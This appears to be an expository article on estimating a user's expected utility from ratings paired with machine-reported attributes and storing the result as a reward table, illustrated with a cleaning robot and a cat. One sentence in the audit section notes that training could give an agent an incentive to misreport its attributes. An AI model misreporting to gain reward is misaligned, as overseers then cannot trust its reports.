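# Estimating a user's expected utility from ratings and machine-reported attributes, and storing the result as a reward table or a fitted function

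## The procedure and the quantity it estimates

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. One way to set the rewards is to estimate them from a person's ratings. The person (the user) rates many situations, a machine (the agent) reports a few attributes of each one, and the average rating for each combination of attributes becomes the reward for that combination. The procedure has no settled name. Its parts come from preference elicitation (the study of how to find out what people want), reward learning, and work on evaluating language models.

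A single trial might go like this. A cleaning robot works in a flat for an hour while the user is out. The user comes home, walks through the rooms and rates the session 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. The robot, which has no access to that number, files a report with two entries: "floor clean: yes" and "something broken: no". Whoever runs the trial stores the rating and the report together. That record is one paired assessment, and the whole procedure consists of collecting many of them and averaging:

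1. Produce a situation, here one cleaning session.
2. Take the user's rating of it.
3. Take the machine's report on the same situation, and let neither side see the other's answer.
4. Store the pair.
5. Repeat with new situations.
6. Sort the pairs into cells, one for each combination of attribute values, and average the ratings in each cell.
7. Use the averages as rewards. From then on, a session earns the agent the average of whichever cell its report falls in.

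The separation in step 3 matters because a user who has already read "floor clean: yes" may rate the description instead of the flat.

With two yes-or-no attributes there are four cells. Suppose that after many sessions the averages come out as follows:

| Floor clean | Something broken | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 80 |
| no | no | 50 |
| yes | yes | 20 |
| no | yes | 15 |

These four numbers are a complete reward table. This user minds breakage much more than dirt, and hardly cares whether the floor is clean once something is broken.

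The user also has a cat, which is a hidden factor because it affects the user's utility but is absent from the report. The robot shut the cat outside in one in five of the clean, unbroken sessions. Those sessions are worth 40 to the user and the rest are worth 90. The average is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, although none of these sessions is worth 80.

### Utility, expected utility, reward and policy

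A utility function gives each situation a number, with higher numbers for situations the user prefers. The numbers must also reflect how strongly the user prefers one situation to another, which decision theorists define using gambles. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) states the standard rule that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the greater expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. By that rule, the user should be indifferent between a session certain to have a utility of 80 and a gamble with a four-in-five chance of a utility of 90 and a one-in-five chance of a utility of 40.

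A user's preferences among gambles determine utility only up to its scale and zero point, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves those preferences unchanged. By convention, the best outcome gets 1 and the worst 0; the robot example uses 100 and 0. It is meaningless to say that an outcome with utility 80 is four times as good as one with utility 20, since moving the zero point changes that ratio. Ratios of differences are meaningful because they are the same on every permissible scale. For example, the step from 50 to 80 is always six times the step from 15 to 20.

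Reward is the number the agent receives in training, and a reward function is the rule that computes it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compare the terms used in several fields. In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of the rewards from one run, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Utility theorists would call that return a utility and its expectation an expected utility. In the cleaning example, each session gives one reward at the end, so the return equals the reward and the table can serve directly as the user's utility function.

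The essay *Utility versus Reward function* defines utility over states of the world and reward over the agent's history of observations and actions. For an agent that knows it will take a finite number of steps, either kind of function can replace the other without changing which policies are best. Utility can vary among worlds that share a history, as long as its expectation over them stays the same. The reward table applies the same idea more coarsely by giving all sessions with the same report the same reward, which depends only on their average utility.

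Having the user rate whole sessions also avoids a confusion that Regan and Boutilier (2012) describe in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. People tend to call a state good partly because it leads to other good states. If the user rated individual moments, a robot on its way to a dirty corner might score well for the cleaning it was about to do, and then receive the reward for the cleaning as well. The arbitrary zero point does no harm when the robot receives one reward per session. It would matter if the robot could choose how many sessions to run, because every entry in the table above is positive and an extra session would always add reward.

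### The average as the best prediction

Write U for the utility of a situation and X for its report. The quantity the procedure estimates is the conditional expected utility

r(x) = E[U | X = x],

the average utility of the situations that receive the report x. For clean and unbroken sessions it is 80.

Of all the functions that use nothing except the report, r predicts utility best if the penalty for a wrong prediction is the square of the error. To see why, take any rival prediction f(X) and split its error into two parts, U − f(X) = (U − r(X)) + (r(X) − f(X)). Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. Within a cell the second part is a constant, while the first part averages to zero because r is the cell's own mean, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

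E[(U − f(X))²] = E[(U − r(X))²] + E[(r(X) − f(X))²].

The first term on the right does not depend on f. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if f equals r in every cell that occurs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the same result for "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's feedback but is not an input to the learned reward. A least-squares fit to the utilities returns the expected utility over the hidden context.

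In the clean, unbroken cell, a prediction of 80 is off by 10 four times in five and by 40 once in five, so its mean squared error is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 400. A prediction of 90 is exactly right four times in five, but its mean squared error is 500. The extra 100 is the squared distance between 90 and 80, as in the formula. The remaining 400 comes from the cat, and no prediction for the cell can remove it.

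A penalty other than squared error would give a different table. Under absolute error the best prediction is the median, which in this cell is 90, and the cat would no longer affect the reward. The reason to use the mean is that a policy's expected utility is the sum, over cells, of the probability of landing in the cell times the average utility there. Suppose a fast policy ends clean and unbroken 70% of the time, dirty and unbroken 10%, and clean but broken 20%. Its average reward is 56 + 5 + 4 = 65. A slower policy that breaks nothing but leaves the floor dirty in 40% of sessions averages 48 + 20 = 68, so an agent trained on the table should prefer it. These averages also equal the user's expected utility, provided that the mix of situations behind each report is the same as it was under the sampling policy, the behaviour that produced the trials.

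The user supplies ratings, not utilities. If each rating equals the utility plus an error, and the errors average to zero within every cell, then the average rating in a cell estimates r(x). The rating of 85 in the opening trial was 5 too low for a session worth 90, but this error does not bias the average if ratings that are too high offset it.

### Paired assessments are not pairwise comparisons

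A paired assessment, which joins a rating and a report on one situation, differs from a pairwise comparison, in which the user sees two situations and picks the better one. Developers usually use pairwise comparisons to build the reward models that train chatbots. They generally fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one option over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their rewards.

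A comparison contains less information than a rating. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that each comparison yields a single bit, which doesn't show how much better the winner is or whether either option is any good. If the robot broke something in both sessions, the user will pick the one with the clean floor, and the record will show that this session won but not that it was worth only 20.

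When there are hidden factors, even many comparisons may not make up for this, because a large gap in utility need not produce a lopsided vote. Suppose every dirty, unbroken session is worth exactly 50, and the user compares such sessions with clean, unbroken ones. The user chooses the clean session four times in five, and the dirty one when the cat is out. A second user cares less about clean floors and more about the cat, and values clean sessions at 55 with the cat in and 0 with the cat out. Clean sessions average 44 for this user, who is therefore better off with the dirty floor but also chooses the clean session four times in five. The Bradley–Terry model gives the clean session the same lead (the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39) when fitted to either user's choices, whereas ratings would distinguish the two users.

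Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the ordering by expected utility, even with unlimited comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit instead recovers the ordering by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes that rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. If the hidden factors scatter utility in the same way for every option, and the scatter is not too odd in shape, comparisons and averages give the same order. The cat breaks that condition because it affects only one of the two cells.

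Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that, even with a single set of preferences and no hidden factors, no training method that uses only comparisons can always select the most preferred language model. In their example, correcting a spelling mistake and correcting medical advice each produce a response that wins nearly every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

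Ratings avoid this result only if the numbers carry information about strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales do, so they ask people how much they would pay for an improvement instead. Much of the existing work with ratings makes weaker assumptions about them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) train on human evaluations of one behaviour at a time, sorted into classes such as "good" and "bad", and Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the classes. Averaging ratings within a cell requires the stronger assumption that the distance from 40 to 50 equals the distance from 80 to 90.

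### Why not write the rewards by hand?

Regan and Boutilier give reasons to expect trouble if the user writes down the numbers directly, even with only four cells. People find it very hard to turn their sense of good and bad into precise quantities, and a full reward function needs a quantity for every state and action. Regan and Boutilier call the assumption that rewards can be observed directly a "convenient fiction". In the robot's case, to write 80 for a clean, unbroken session, the user would also have to know how often the robot shuts the cat out and do the weighting in their head. With ratings of actual sessions, the weighting happens automatically.

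Specialists also get hand-written rewards wrong. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 rewarded behaviour the designers thought would help, instead of the outcomes they wanted. One penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Even in a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty, practitioners in earlier research struggled to design a good reward, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses that world as its test bed.

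Language models have since taken over much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that their reward functions typically far surpass human-written ones, so saving effort is now a weak argument for ratings. A better argument is that ratings tie the reward to people's judgments. In the same work, two raters watched simulated humanoids that had learned from machine-written rewards. Nine of 67 policies scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a small panel, but a larger one would almost certainly disapprove of the itch-scratching robot.

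Ratings would only partly fix this. They base each cell's value on what the user thinks of the results, but they cannot add an attribute to the report. If the report omits contact force, painful and painless scratching share a cell and get the same reward.

Both the table and the idea of asking users about combinations of attributes have precedents. In 2009, Singh and colleagues searched through rewards that assigned a value to each combination of a few features, such as an agent's hunger and thirst, but they chose the values by how well the trained agent performed, not by users' ratings. In a closer precedent, *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) elicited people's utilities for help with highlighting text in PowerPoint. They covered 18 combinations of three attributes: how much the user needed help, how many icons the toolbar offered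 and how much effort its best suggestion saved. Participants in one condition did ten tasks with each of two options before saying which they preferred. The experimenters set the attributes themselves, so no machine reported them, and participants chose between a fixed interface and a gamble instead of giving ratings.

### What must hold

The averages are worth using as rewards only if the ratings rise linearly with utility, apart from errors that average out within each cell. A user who rates everything 5 points too high only moves the zero point, because every average rises by the same amount. If the user is too generous only when the floor gleams, the clean cells come out too high relative to the dirty ones, and the agent will give up too much for a shiny floor. Each cell the agent is likely to reach needs enough ratings for the errors to average out. The situations behind each report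 must also remain similar to the ones the user rated, and training on the rewards can change those situations.

The reports need not be accurate. Because r(x) is an average over situations that received a given report, it already includes the robot's mistakes. If one in ten floors that the robot reports as clean is sticky, the average includes the user's lower ratings for those sessions. Accurate reports improve predictions, but the definition requires only that the robot keep reporting as it did during the trials. For example, a new camera that notices more dirt would make the old table wrong, even though the reports would be more accurate.

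## Choosing the attributes the machine reports

The robot reports two attributes, and neither describes the cat. A designer can judge a proposed set of attributes by four criteria. The attributes should explain most of the variation in the user's ratings, the machine should be able to report them accurately, and the user should recognise them as things that matter. There should also be few of them, because each new attribute multiplies the number of table cells that need ratings.

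These tests resemble advice from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) say that attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Minutes spent vacuuming" is not direct. The robot could report it perfectly, but the user wants a clean floor, and the robot could spend an hour on one spot.

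### Drawing up a list

Asking users what matters to them can miss many attributes, because people forget a lot. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), business students listed everything relevant to choosing a business school, then ticked the objectives that applied on a master list of 28. In the 62 usable responses, students had on average thought of about 6 of the ticked objectives themselves and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list.

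Some of those extra objectives may matter little, since ticking a box is easy. But the students, who had recently made this very decision, also ranked their ten most important objectives, and on average they had failed to think of four of them. About 71% had overlooked at least one of their top five, and 10% had overlooked the most important one.

It is therefore better to show the user a long list of attributes and let them cross things out. A cat owner who forgets to mention the cat will probably still leave "pets safe and indoors" on the list. Language models can also propose attributes, as a later section describes.

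### How much the attributes explain

The usual measure of explanatory power is the share of the variance in ratings that the cell averages account for:

R² = (variance of the cell averages, weighted by how often each cell occurs) / (variance of all ratings).

Suppose 60% of the robot's sessions end clean and unbroken, 20% dirty and unbroken, 10% clean but broken, and 10% dirty and broken. The cell averages of 80, 50, 20 and 15 then have a variance of about 620. The cat adds 0.6 × 400 = 240. If nothing else affects utility within a cell, and the user's ratings are typically off by 5 points, rating error adds another 25. The total is 885, so the robot's two attributes explain 620/885, or 70%. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other reports:

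| Attributes in the report | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| something broken | 55% |
| something broken, floor clean | 70% |
| something broken, floor clean, cat shut out | 97% |

Adding the cat improves the report more than adding the floor did, even though the robot's job is cleaning. The last 3% is error in the ratings, which no attribute can explain. The designer should compute the share explained on ratings that were not used to compute the averages, because otherwise a table with one rating per cell would score 100%.

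Siththaranjan and colleagues used an equivalent measure on comparisons of chatbot responses. Some raters picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Using a model that estimates both the average utility and its spread, the researchers found an explained share of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. The share fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two sets and omitted one attribute, the criterion each rater had used.

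R² is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the robot left the front door open once in 1,000 sessions, and the user rated those sessions 0, the open door would account for less than half a percent of the variance in ratings. The robot should still report it, since a trained agent might leave the door open much more often. It is also a mistake to add every attribute that affects the ratings. A bad day at work may lower the user's ratings, but the robot cannot influence the user's job, and if bad days are equally common in every cell, they don't change the differences between cells.

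### Spotting a missing attribute

The user can also find a hidden factor by looking at the ratings within a single cell. In the clean, unbroken cell, the ratings bunch around 90 and 40, with almost none near the average of 80. Their standard deviation is about 21, roughly four times the 5 that rating error alone would produce, so something outside the report is affecting the user.

When sessions with the same report get different ratings, the shape of the spread is a clue to what the report is missing. Two peaks suggest a factor that is either present or absent, such as whether the cat was outside. A single broad hump suggests a matter of degree, such as how much noise the robot made, or several small factors combined. The designer can take one session from each peak and ask the user what the difference was. Because both sessions have the same report, any true answer will be something the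 report leaves out.

The spread of rewards is harder to recover from pairwise comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse "anchor" labels to the comparisons so that a model can separate the average reward from its variance.

A robot that learns from demonstrations can also use variation to decide what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks about features that vary widely between demonstrations. A person who cares about a feature usually holds it steady, so wide variation may mean that the person is indifferent to the feature or hasn't thought about it.

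Ratings can have a narrow spread even when the report leaves out something the user cares about. If the robot had shut the cat out in every clean, unbroken session, the ratings for those sessions would form a single peak at 40, and the user's dislike of finding the cat outside would look like a dislike of clean floors. Telling the two apart requires some clean, unbroken sessions with the cat shut out and some with it left inside.

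### Attributes that each user defines differently

"Safe" is a natural attribute for a car, but a parent may be thinking of airbags and child restraints, while a sports car owner may be thinking of brakes and roll bars. If the designer picks one definition for everybody, the machine will report something that some users didn't ask about.

Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, let each user keep their own definition of an attribute such as safety, and learn it by asking the user questions. They assume that a car counts as safe if its catalogue features meet every condition in the user's definition. The user's utility for a car is the value of its catalogue features, plus a bonus if the car is safe by that definition. The definition, the bonus and the values of the catalogue features are all unknown at the start.

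The system asks two kinds of question: whether the user considers a certain car safe, and which of two cars the user prefers. Each answer rules out some definitions of safety and some values. The system then recommends the car with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the user could lose by taking that car instead of their true favourite, under any definition and values not yet ruled out. If uncertainty about the definition contributes more to the maximum regret than uncertainty about the values, the next question is usually about safety. Otherwise it is about preference.

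The system often does not need to learn the whole definition. For example, once it knows that the user's idea of safety requires side airbags and that no car in the price range has them, the remaining conditions make no difference.

Boutilier and colleagues tested this on simulated users choosing among about 2,100 products with 20 yes-or-no features, where the personal definition involved up to five of them. Mixing the two kinds of question halved the maximum regret in about 12 questions. The actual loss fell faster, to roughly 2% of its starting value after 10 questions, and the system found the best product after about 30 on average. With definitions of up to ten features, 100 questions cut the maximum regret to about a sixth. The simulated users never changed their minds or made mistakes, so real people would probably need more questions.

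A personal attribute reduces the number of cells in a reward table. The attribute "safe by this user's definition" needs only two cells, compared with 32 for five yes-or-no features. The smaller table loses nothing if the user cares about the five features only because of safety. The cleaning robot could likewise show its owner photographs of floors and ask which ones count as clean, to learn the owner's definition.

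That would settle the user's threshold for applying a word, but it is harder to handle people using one word for different qualities. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two cases in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*. Two people may agree on which films are more violent but disagree on how much violence makes a film "violent". If one person calls slapstick funny and another means dry political satire, however, they will rank films differently, and no change of threshold will reconcile their rankings.

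Göpfert and colleagues separate such meanings by sorting users into groups. They fit one meaning to each group, move each user to the group whose meaning fits best, and repeat these two steps. In simulated data where a label had three meanings, treating it as one attribute predicted users' labelling with about 62% accuracy, and separating the meanings raised this to 92%. For labels with a single meaning, accuracy hardly changed, so the method did not seem to produce false distinctions. On real film data, their models predicted "sci-fi" much better than "funny" (about 91% against 78%).

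After a few questions, the system may still be unsure what even one user means by an attribute such as "violent". *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) handles this by averaging over the possible meanings when interpreting an answer. A request for something "less violent" then reveals less about the user's tastes if the system is unsure what "violent" means.

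### Attributes whose importance depends on context

The distance between a robot's hand and the stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot but hardly at all when it is off. A table can easily represent this if the report includes the stove's heat, because "hot and close" then has its own cell, but adding heat means the table needs more cells.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) adjust the attribute instead. Their "calibrated feature" combines the raw distance with the rest of the scene into a number for how well the robot is keeping its distance in that scene. When the stove is off, every distance should get the same number.

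People teach the robot this adjustment by answering questions about one feature at a time. Each question shows two scenes and asks in which one the robot better respects the feature, given the context, or whether the two are equal. For distance from a laptop, a person would choose a scene with an empty coffee mug over one with a full mug dangerously close to the keyboard. After learning the adjusted features, the robot asks which scenes the person prefers overall and uses the answers to weigh the features against each other.

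Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tried this with simulated people and a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The rival methods learned only from overall preferences and got the same number of questions in the first stage. The researchers measured how often each learned reward scored the better of two new scenes higher. In the block task, where only stove distance depended on context, the new method reached 80% accuracy after five overall comparisons, and the best rival reached 65%.

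That 15-point gap was the largest, and the test favored the new method, which could use all 100 of its first-stage questions on the only feature that depended on context. When all three features depended on context and each method had 300 first-stage questions, the new method led by 4 to 9 points after five comparisons. The simulated people also weighed the features additively, as the method assumes.

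The researchers then asked 12 real people to teach two features, distance from a person and distance from the stove, with 100 questions for each. The participants rated four versions of each feature without knowing how many answers had gone into it. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average scores were:

| Answers used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

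Fifty questions were almost as good as a hundred, and the researchers expected a hundred to take eight to ten minutes. That is a modest amount of time for one attribute, but it would add up over a long list.

The participants wanted different things. Six said that, as a general rule, the robot should keep sharper utensils farther from a person, and the other six described five variations on that rule. One participant wanted the robot's hand kept away from the space above the stove when the stove was off, a preference that a designer who copied the majority's rule would have missed.

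### How finely to divide an attribute

The utensils in that study had four levels of sharpness: spoon, spatula, fork and knife. Two participants considered the spoon and spatula equally sharp, so three levels would have been enough for them. A third didn't mind where the spoon and spatula went but wanted the fork and knife kept at a distance, so two levels would have been enough. If a user rates two levels the same, the designer can merge them.

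The number of cells is the product of the number of levels in each attribute, so adding levels quickly increases the number of ratings needed. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 cells, and collecting 30 ratings in each would take over 30,000 trials. With three levels each, the same ten attributes would give 59,049 cells.

The benefit of adding levels also shrinks quickly. Suppose dirt is spread evenly over some range and utility falls linearly as dirt increases. Dividing the range into k equal levels then explains 1 − 1/k² of the variation in utility due to dirt. Two levels explain 75%, three explain 89%, four explain 94% and five explain 96%. If utility drops sharply at some point, for instance when the floor becomes sticky, two levels divided at that point may be enough.

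Coarse levels have a drawback in training, because an agent that earns the full reward for any floor above the "clean" threshold gets no more reward for cleaning further.

### What mistaken reports do to the averages

The remaining test is accuracy. Consider only the clean-floor sessions, which are worth 80 if nothing breaks and 20 if something does. Suppose the robot gets "something broken" wrong 10% of the time in either direction, so that it misses one breakage in ten and raises a false alarm in one unbroken session in ten. If b is the share of sessions in which something breaks, Bayes' rule gives

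P(broken | reported broken) = 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)).

When half the sessions involve a breakage, the fraction of sessions reported as broken that did involve one is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Sessions the robot reports as broken therefore average 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26, and those it reports as unbroken likewise average 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74.

Now suppose that only one session in ten involves a breakage. In 100 sessions, the robot breaks something in 10 and reports 9 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 9 of the 90 sessions without a breakage. Half of its 18 reports of breakage are therefore false, so those 18 sessions average 50. Of the other 82 sessions, 81 have no breakage, so their average is (81 × 80 + 1 × 20)/82, or about 79. The robot is exactly as accurate as before, but the sessions it reports as breakages are now much less bad on average. *Correction of estimator bias in linear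 regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) gives the general formula for any number of categories.

Each pair of averages is correct for the trials that produced it, but the averages become inaccurate when the breakage rate changes, and reducing that rate is presumably the point of training the robot. Suppose the trials had breakages in half the sessions, giving a table of 74 and 26, and the trained robot then breaks something in only one session in ten. The user's average utility rises from 50 to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74. The average reward rises from 50 to only 0.82 × 74 + 0.18 × 26, or about 65, so it reflects about 15 points of the 24-point improvement.

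### Correcting the table with an audit

An audit can fix this. Someone checks a random sample of sessions, records whether anything was really broken, and compares the answers with the robot's reports. The auditor does not need the user's ratings. Suppose the audit shows that, in every 100 sessions, 81 of the 82 "unbroken" reports and 9 of the 18 "broken" reports are correct. If u is the true average for unbroken sessions and v the true average for broken ones, the two cell averages give two equations:

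(81u + v)/82 = 79.27 and (u + v)/2 = 50.

Their solution is u = 80 and v = 20. The designer can use those values and the robot's error rates to recalculate the table for any breakage rate.

It is also possible to choose rewards that need no recalculation. Let p be the reward for a report of "unbroken" and q the reward for "broken". An unbroken session should earn 80 on average, and a broken one 20, after allowing for mistakes:

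0.9p + 0.1q = 80 and 0.1p + 0.9q = 20.

This gives p = 87.5 and q = 12.5. For the careful robot, the average reward is 0.82 × 87.5 + 0.18 × 12.5 = 74, as it should be, and the averages match at every breakage rate. The correction makes the rewards noisier, because a single mistake now moves the reward by 75 points. If the robot were wrong 40% of the time, the two rewards would have to be 200 and −100. At 50%, the reports would carry no information, so no correction would be possible.

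Economists have run into the same problem with AI-generated labels. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) re-examined the link between wages and remote work in online job advertisements, which a language model had labelled as remote or not. Although the labels were highly accurate, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the error-corrected confidence intervals. The researchers also show that uncorrected intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so biased results look precise.

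Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, warn that error rates below 1% can still cause substantial bias. This can happen when an event is rare. If the robot broke something in one session in 100 and was wrong 1% of the time, half of its reports of breakage would be false and that cell would again average 50.

The audit has to be large enough to measure the robot's errors. In 100 random sessions with a 10% breakage rate, the auditor would see about ten breakages and the robot would have missed about one of them, which gives only a very rough estimate of its miss rate. Christensen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by simulating true and reported labels together, using the error rates from the audit, and widening the confidence interval to reflect the audit's size.

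These corrections assume that the robot's mistakes don't depend on how bad the breakage was. If it detects smashed vases but misses chipped cups, the breakages it misses are worth more than 20 to the user, and the equations give the wrong answer. Splitting the attribute into "minor" and "major" breakage would help. The error rates must also stay the same after the audit, but training could change them by giving an agent an incentive to misreport.

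The user is often the most convenient auditor, because they have already walked through the flat. After some sessions, the user can answer questions about whether the floor was clean and whether anything was broken. These questions should come after the rating, so that they do not influence it.

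## Asking the user for a rating

A user could rate a cleaning session by giving it a number from 0 to 100, putting it in a category such as "good", saying whether it was better than yesterday's, or naming a gamble they would swap it for. These methods measure different things, and only the gamble is designed to measure utility.

| Format | Example | What the answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | How good was this session, from 0 to 100? | A position between two end points |
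| Ordered category | Was it bad, fair or good? | A range on the user's own scale |
| Choice between two | Was it better than yesterday's? | The order of two sessions |
| Difference in value | What would you pay to have today's session instead of yesterday's? | The size of a gap |
| Standard gamble | What chance of the best outcome, with the worst one otherwise, would be just as good? | A utility |

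*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines thumbs-up ratings with choices between two items. A few ratings are enough to show roughly how good an item is, but choices are better at separating items of similar quality. The method therefore relies more on ratings at first and shifts to choices once only a few candidates remain.

Questions about differences lie in between. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems* (Perrault and Boutilier, 2019), a heating system asks the user what saving on electricity would make a one-degree change acceptable for an hour. The answer gives the difference in utility between two states, but not the utility of either.

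### A standard gamble, step by step

Hui and Boutilier give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome, the user names the probability p at which they would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the outcome's utility is also p. In an example from Boutilier's *2534 Lecture 3* (2014), a buyer is indifferent between one car and a gamble with an 85% chance of the best car and a 15% chance of the worst, so the first car has a utility of 0.85.

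The cleaning robot's user could value a clean, unbroken session with the cat shut out in the same way. The best outcome could be a spotless flat with the cat asleep on the sofa, and the worst a flooded flat with the cat missing. An interviewer can approach p from above and below. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma* describes interviews that did this, starting with a 100% chance of perfect health and then switching to 0%. The robot's user might swap the session for an 80% chance of the best outcome but not for 10%, then for 60% but not for 30%, and be unable to decide at 40%. The session would then have a utility of 0.4, or 40 on the robot's scale.

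Hui and Boutilier think it is practically impossible for people to name such a probability with confidence. They instead ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user would prefer this outcome to a gamble with a 50% chance of the best one. Each answer rules out part of the scale, and three or four answers can locate a utility to within 0.1.

### Why a rating may not be a utility

Ratings are much easier to collect. In the same oesophageal cancer study, patients rated each state of health by marking a cross on a 100-millimetre line from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". According to the study, such scores often do not count as true utilities because the question involves no risk.

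A person can sincerely put a session halfway along the line and still refuse to swap it for an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. Bleichrodt and Johannesson suggest that ratings may measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another when no risk is involved, and they propose a consistency test to check whether a given person's ratings do. Ratings that pass may still need converting before they can predict choices among gambles.

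*Cost effectiveness of outpatient treatment for febrile neutropaenia in adult cancer patients* uses one such conversion on ratings from 77 patients. With both scales running from 0 to 1, the formula is

utility = 1 − (1 − rating)^1.61.

A rating of 0.5 becomes a utility of 0.67, while 0 and 1 stay where they are.

Suppose this curve describes the robot's user. The user gives every session in one cell a rating of 50. In a second cell, they rate 60% of the sessions 100 and the rest 0. The second cell has a higher average rating than the first (60 against 50) but a lower expected utility (60 against 67), so a table of average ratings would lead the agent to choose the wrong cell. The designer would have to convert each rating to a utility before averaging. Converting the averages instead would give the second cell 77 and the first 67, which is still the wrong order.

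No single curve is safe to use for everyone. *Mapping between Visual Analogue Scale and Standard Gamble data* finds that a cubic curve fits British health data much better than a power curve like the one above, with a mean error of 0.025 instead of 0.135. Both curves come from questions about illness and death, and a user may be far less cautious about floors. It is better to ask the user gamble questions about a handful of sessions spread along the scale, and to draw that user's own curve from the answers.

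Gambles also produce errors. In *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy*, ratings were lower than standard-gamble scores in every scenario. The study suggests that this is because people dislike risk and overestimate small percentages. A utility should reflect dislike of risk, but overestimating a 5% chance of disaster makes people demand better odds, which pushes the measured utility too high. Presentation also matters. In *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble*, using boards and cards instead of a printed booklet affected the relationship with ratings more than the choice between the standard gamble and a rival method did.

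### Experienced and imagined situations

The robot's user rates sessions that have happened. Describing sessions for the user to imagine would be quicker, and there is little alternative when the session involves a flooded flat.

Hui and Boutilier compared the two approaches using their PowerPoint toolbars. Thirteen people answered questions about gambles using descriptions and screenshots. Eight others did ten tasks with each option before answering each question. For a gamble with a 70% chance of the best toolbar, seven of the ten tasks used the best toolbar and three used the worst, in random order.

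When the researchers tested all the outcomes together, the two groups' average utilities differed significantly (p < 0.01). The people who had used the toolbars valued most outcomes more highly. Hui and Boutilier think that people who only imagine a toolbar underestimate how much it helps over many tasks. But those who had used the toolbars gave a lower value to one with ten similar-looking icons, one of them exactly right, perhaps because the right icon was hard to find.

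The evidence is weak. Only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly on its own, about what chance would produce, and 21 people are very few for a joint test of so many outcomes. Hui and Boutilier believe that experienced utilities are closer to people's true preferences, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish this.

Experience was also expensive. The hands-on interviews took two hours on average, against 30 minutes for the imagined ones, and the participants tired early. The researchers then tried two shortcuts:

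- Nine people had a training session and then answered only imagined questions. This took 30 minutes, but their utilities were generally lower than those of people with no experience at all. They may have noticed the trouble of searching the toolbar without using it long enough to see the benefit.
- Eight people had the training session and five hands-on questions before the imagined ones. This took an hour, and the pattern of their answers came closer to that of the hands-on group.

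In Perrault and Boutilier's simulation of home heating, users make larger errors and need more effort to answer when the states in a question are further from anything they have recently experienced. A question about summer temperatures is therefore harder in January. The model expresses the effort as a cost in dollars. Because all the users were simulated, the effect of recent experience is an assumption of the model.

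Over 1,000 simulated hours, a controller that asked a question every hour earned $664 on average after the cost of its questions, while one that asked only when it estimated the answer was worth the effort earned $892. The selective controller asked about 180 questions, which cost the user $58 instead of $348, and its temperature decisions were almost as good. A controller that did nothing earned $514, and one that knew the user's preferences from the start earned $1,248.

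In a second simulation, the season jumped from winter to summer, and the quality of the controllers' decisions fell by about 17%. The selective controller began asking more questions. When winter returned, it didn't need to ask more because it still had the earlier answers.

If the model is roughly right, the user should rate the robot's work soon after walking through the flat. The user will still have to imagine rare disasters, so answers about them deserve less confidence.

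### End points, hidden reports and the right to decline

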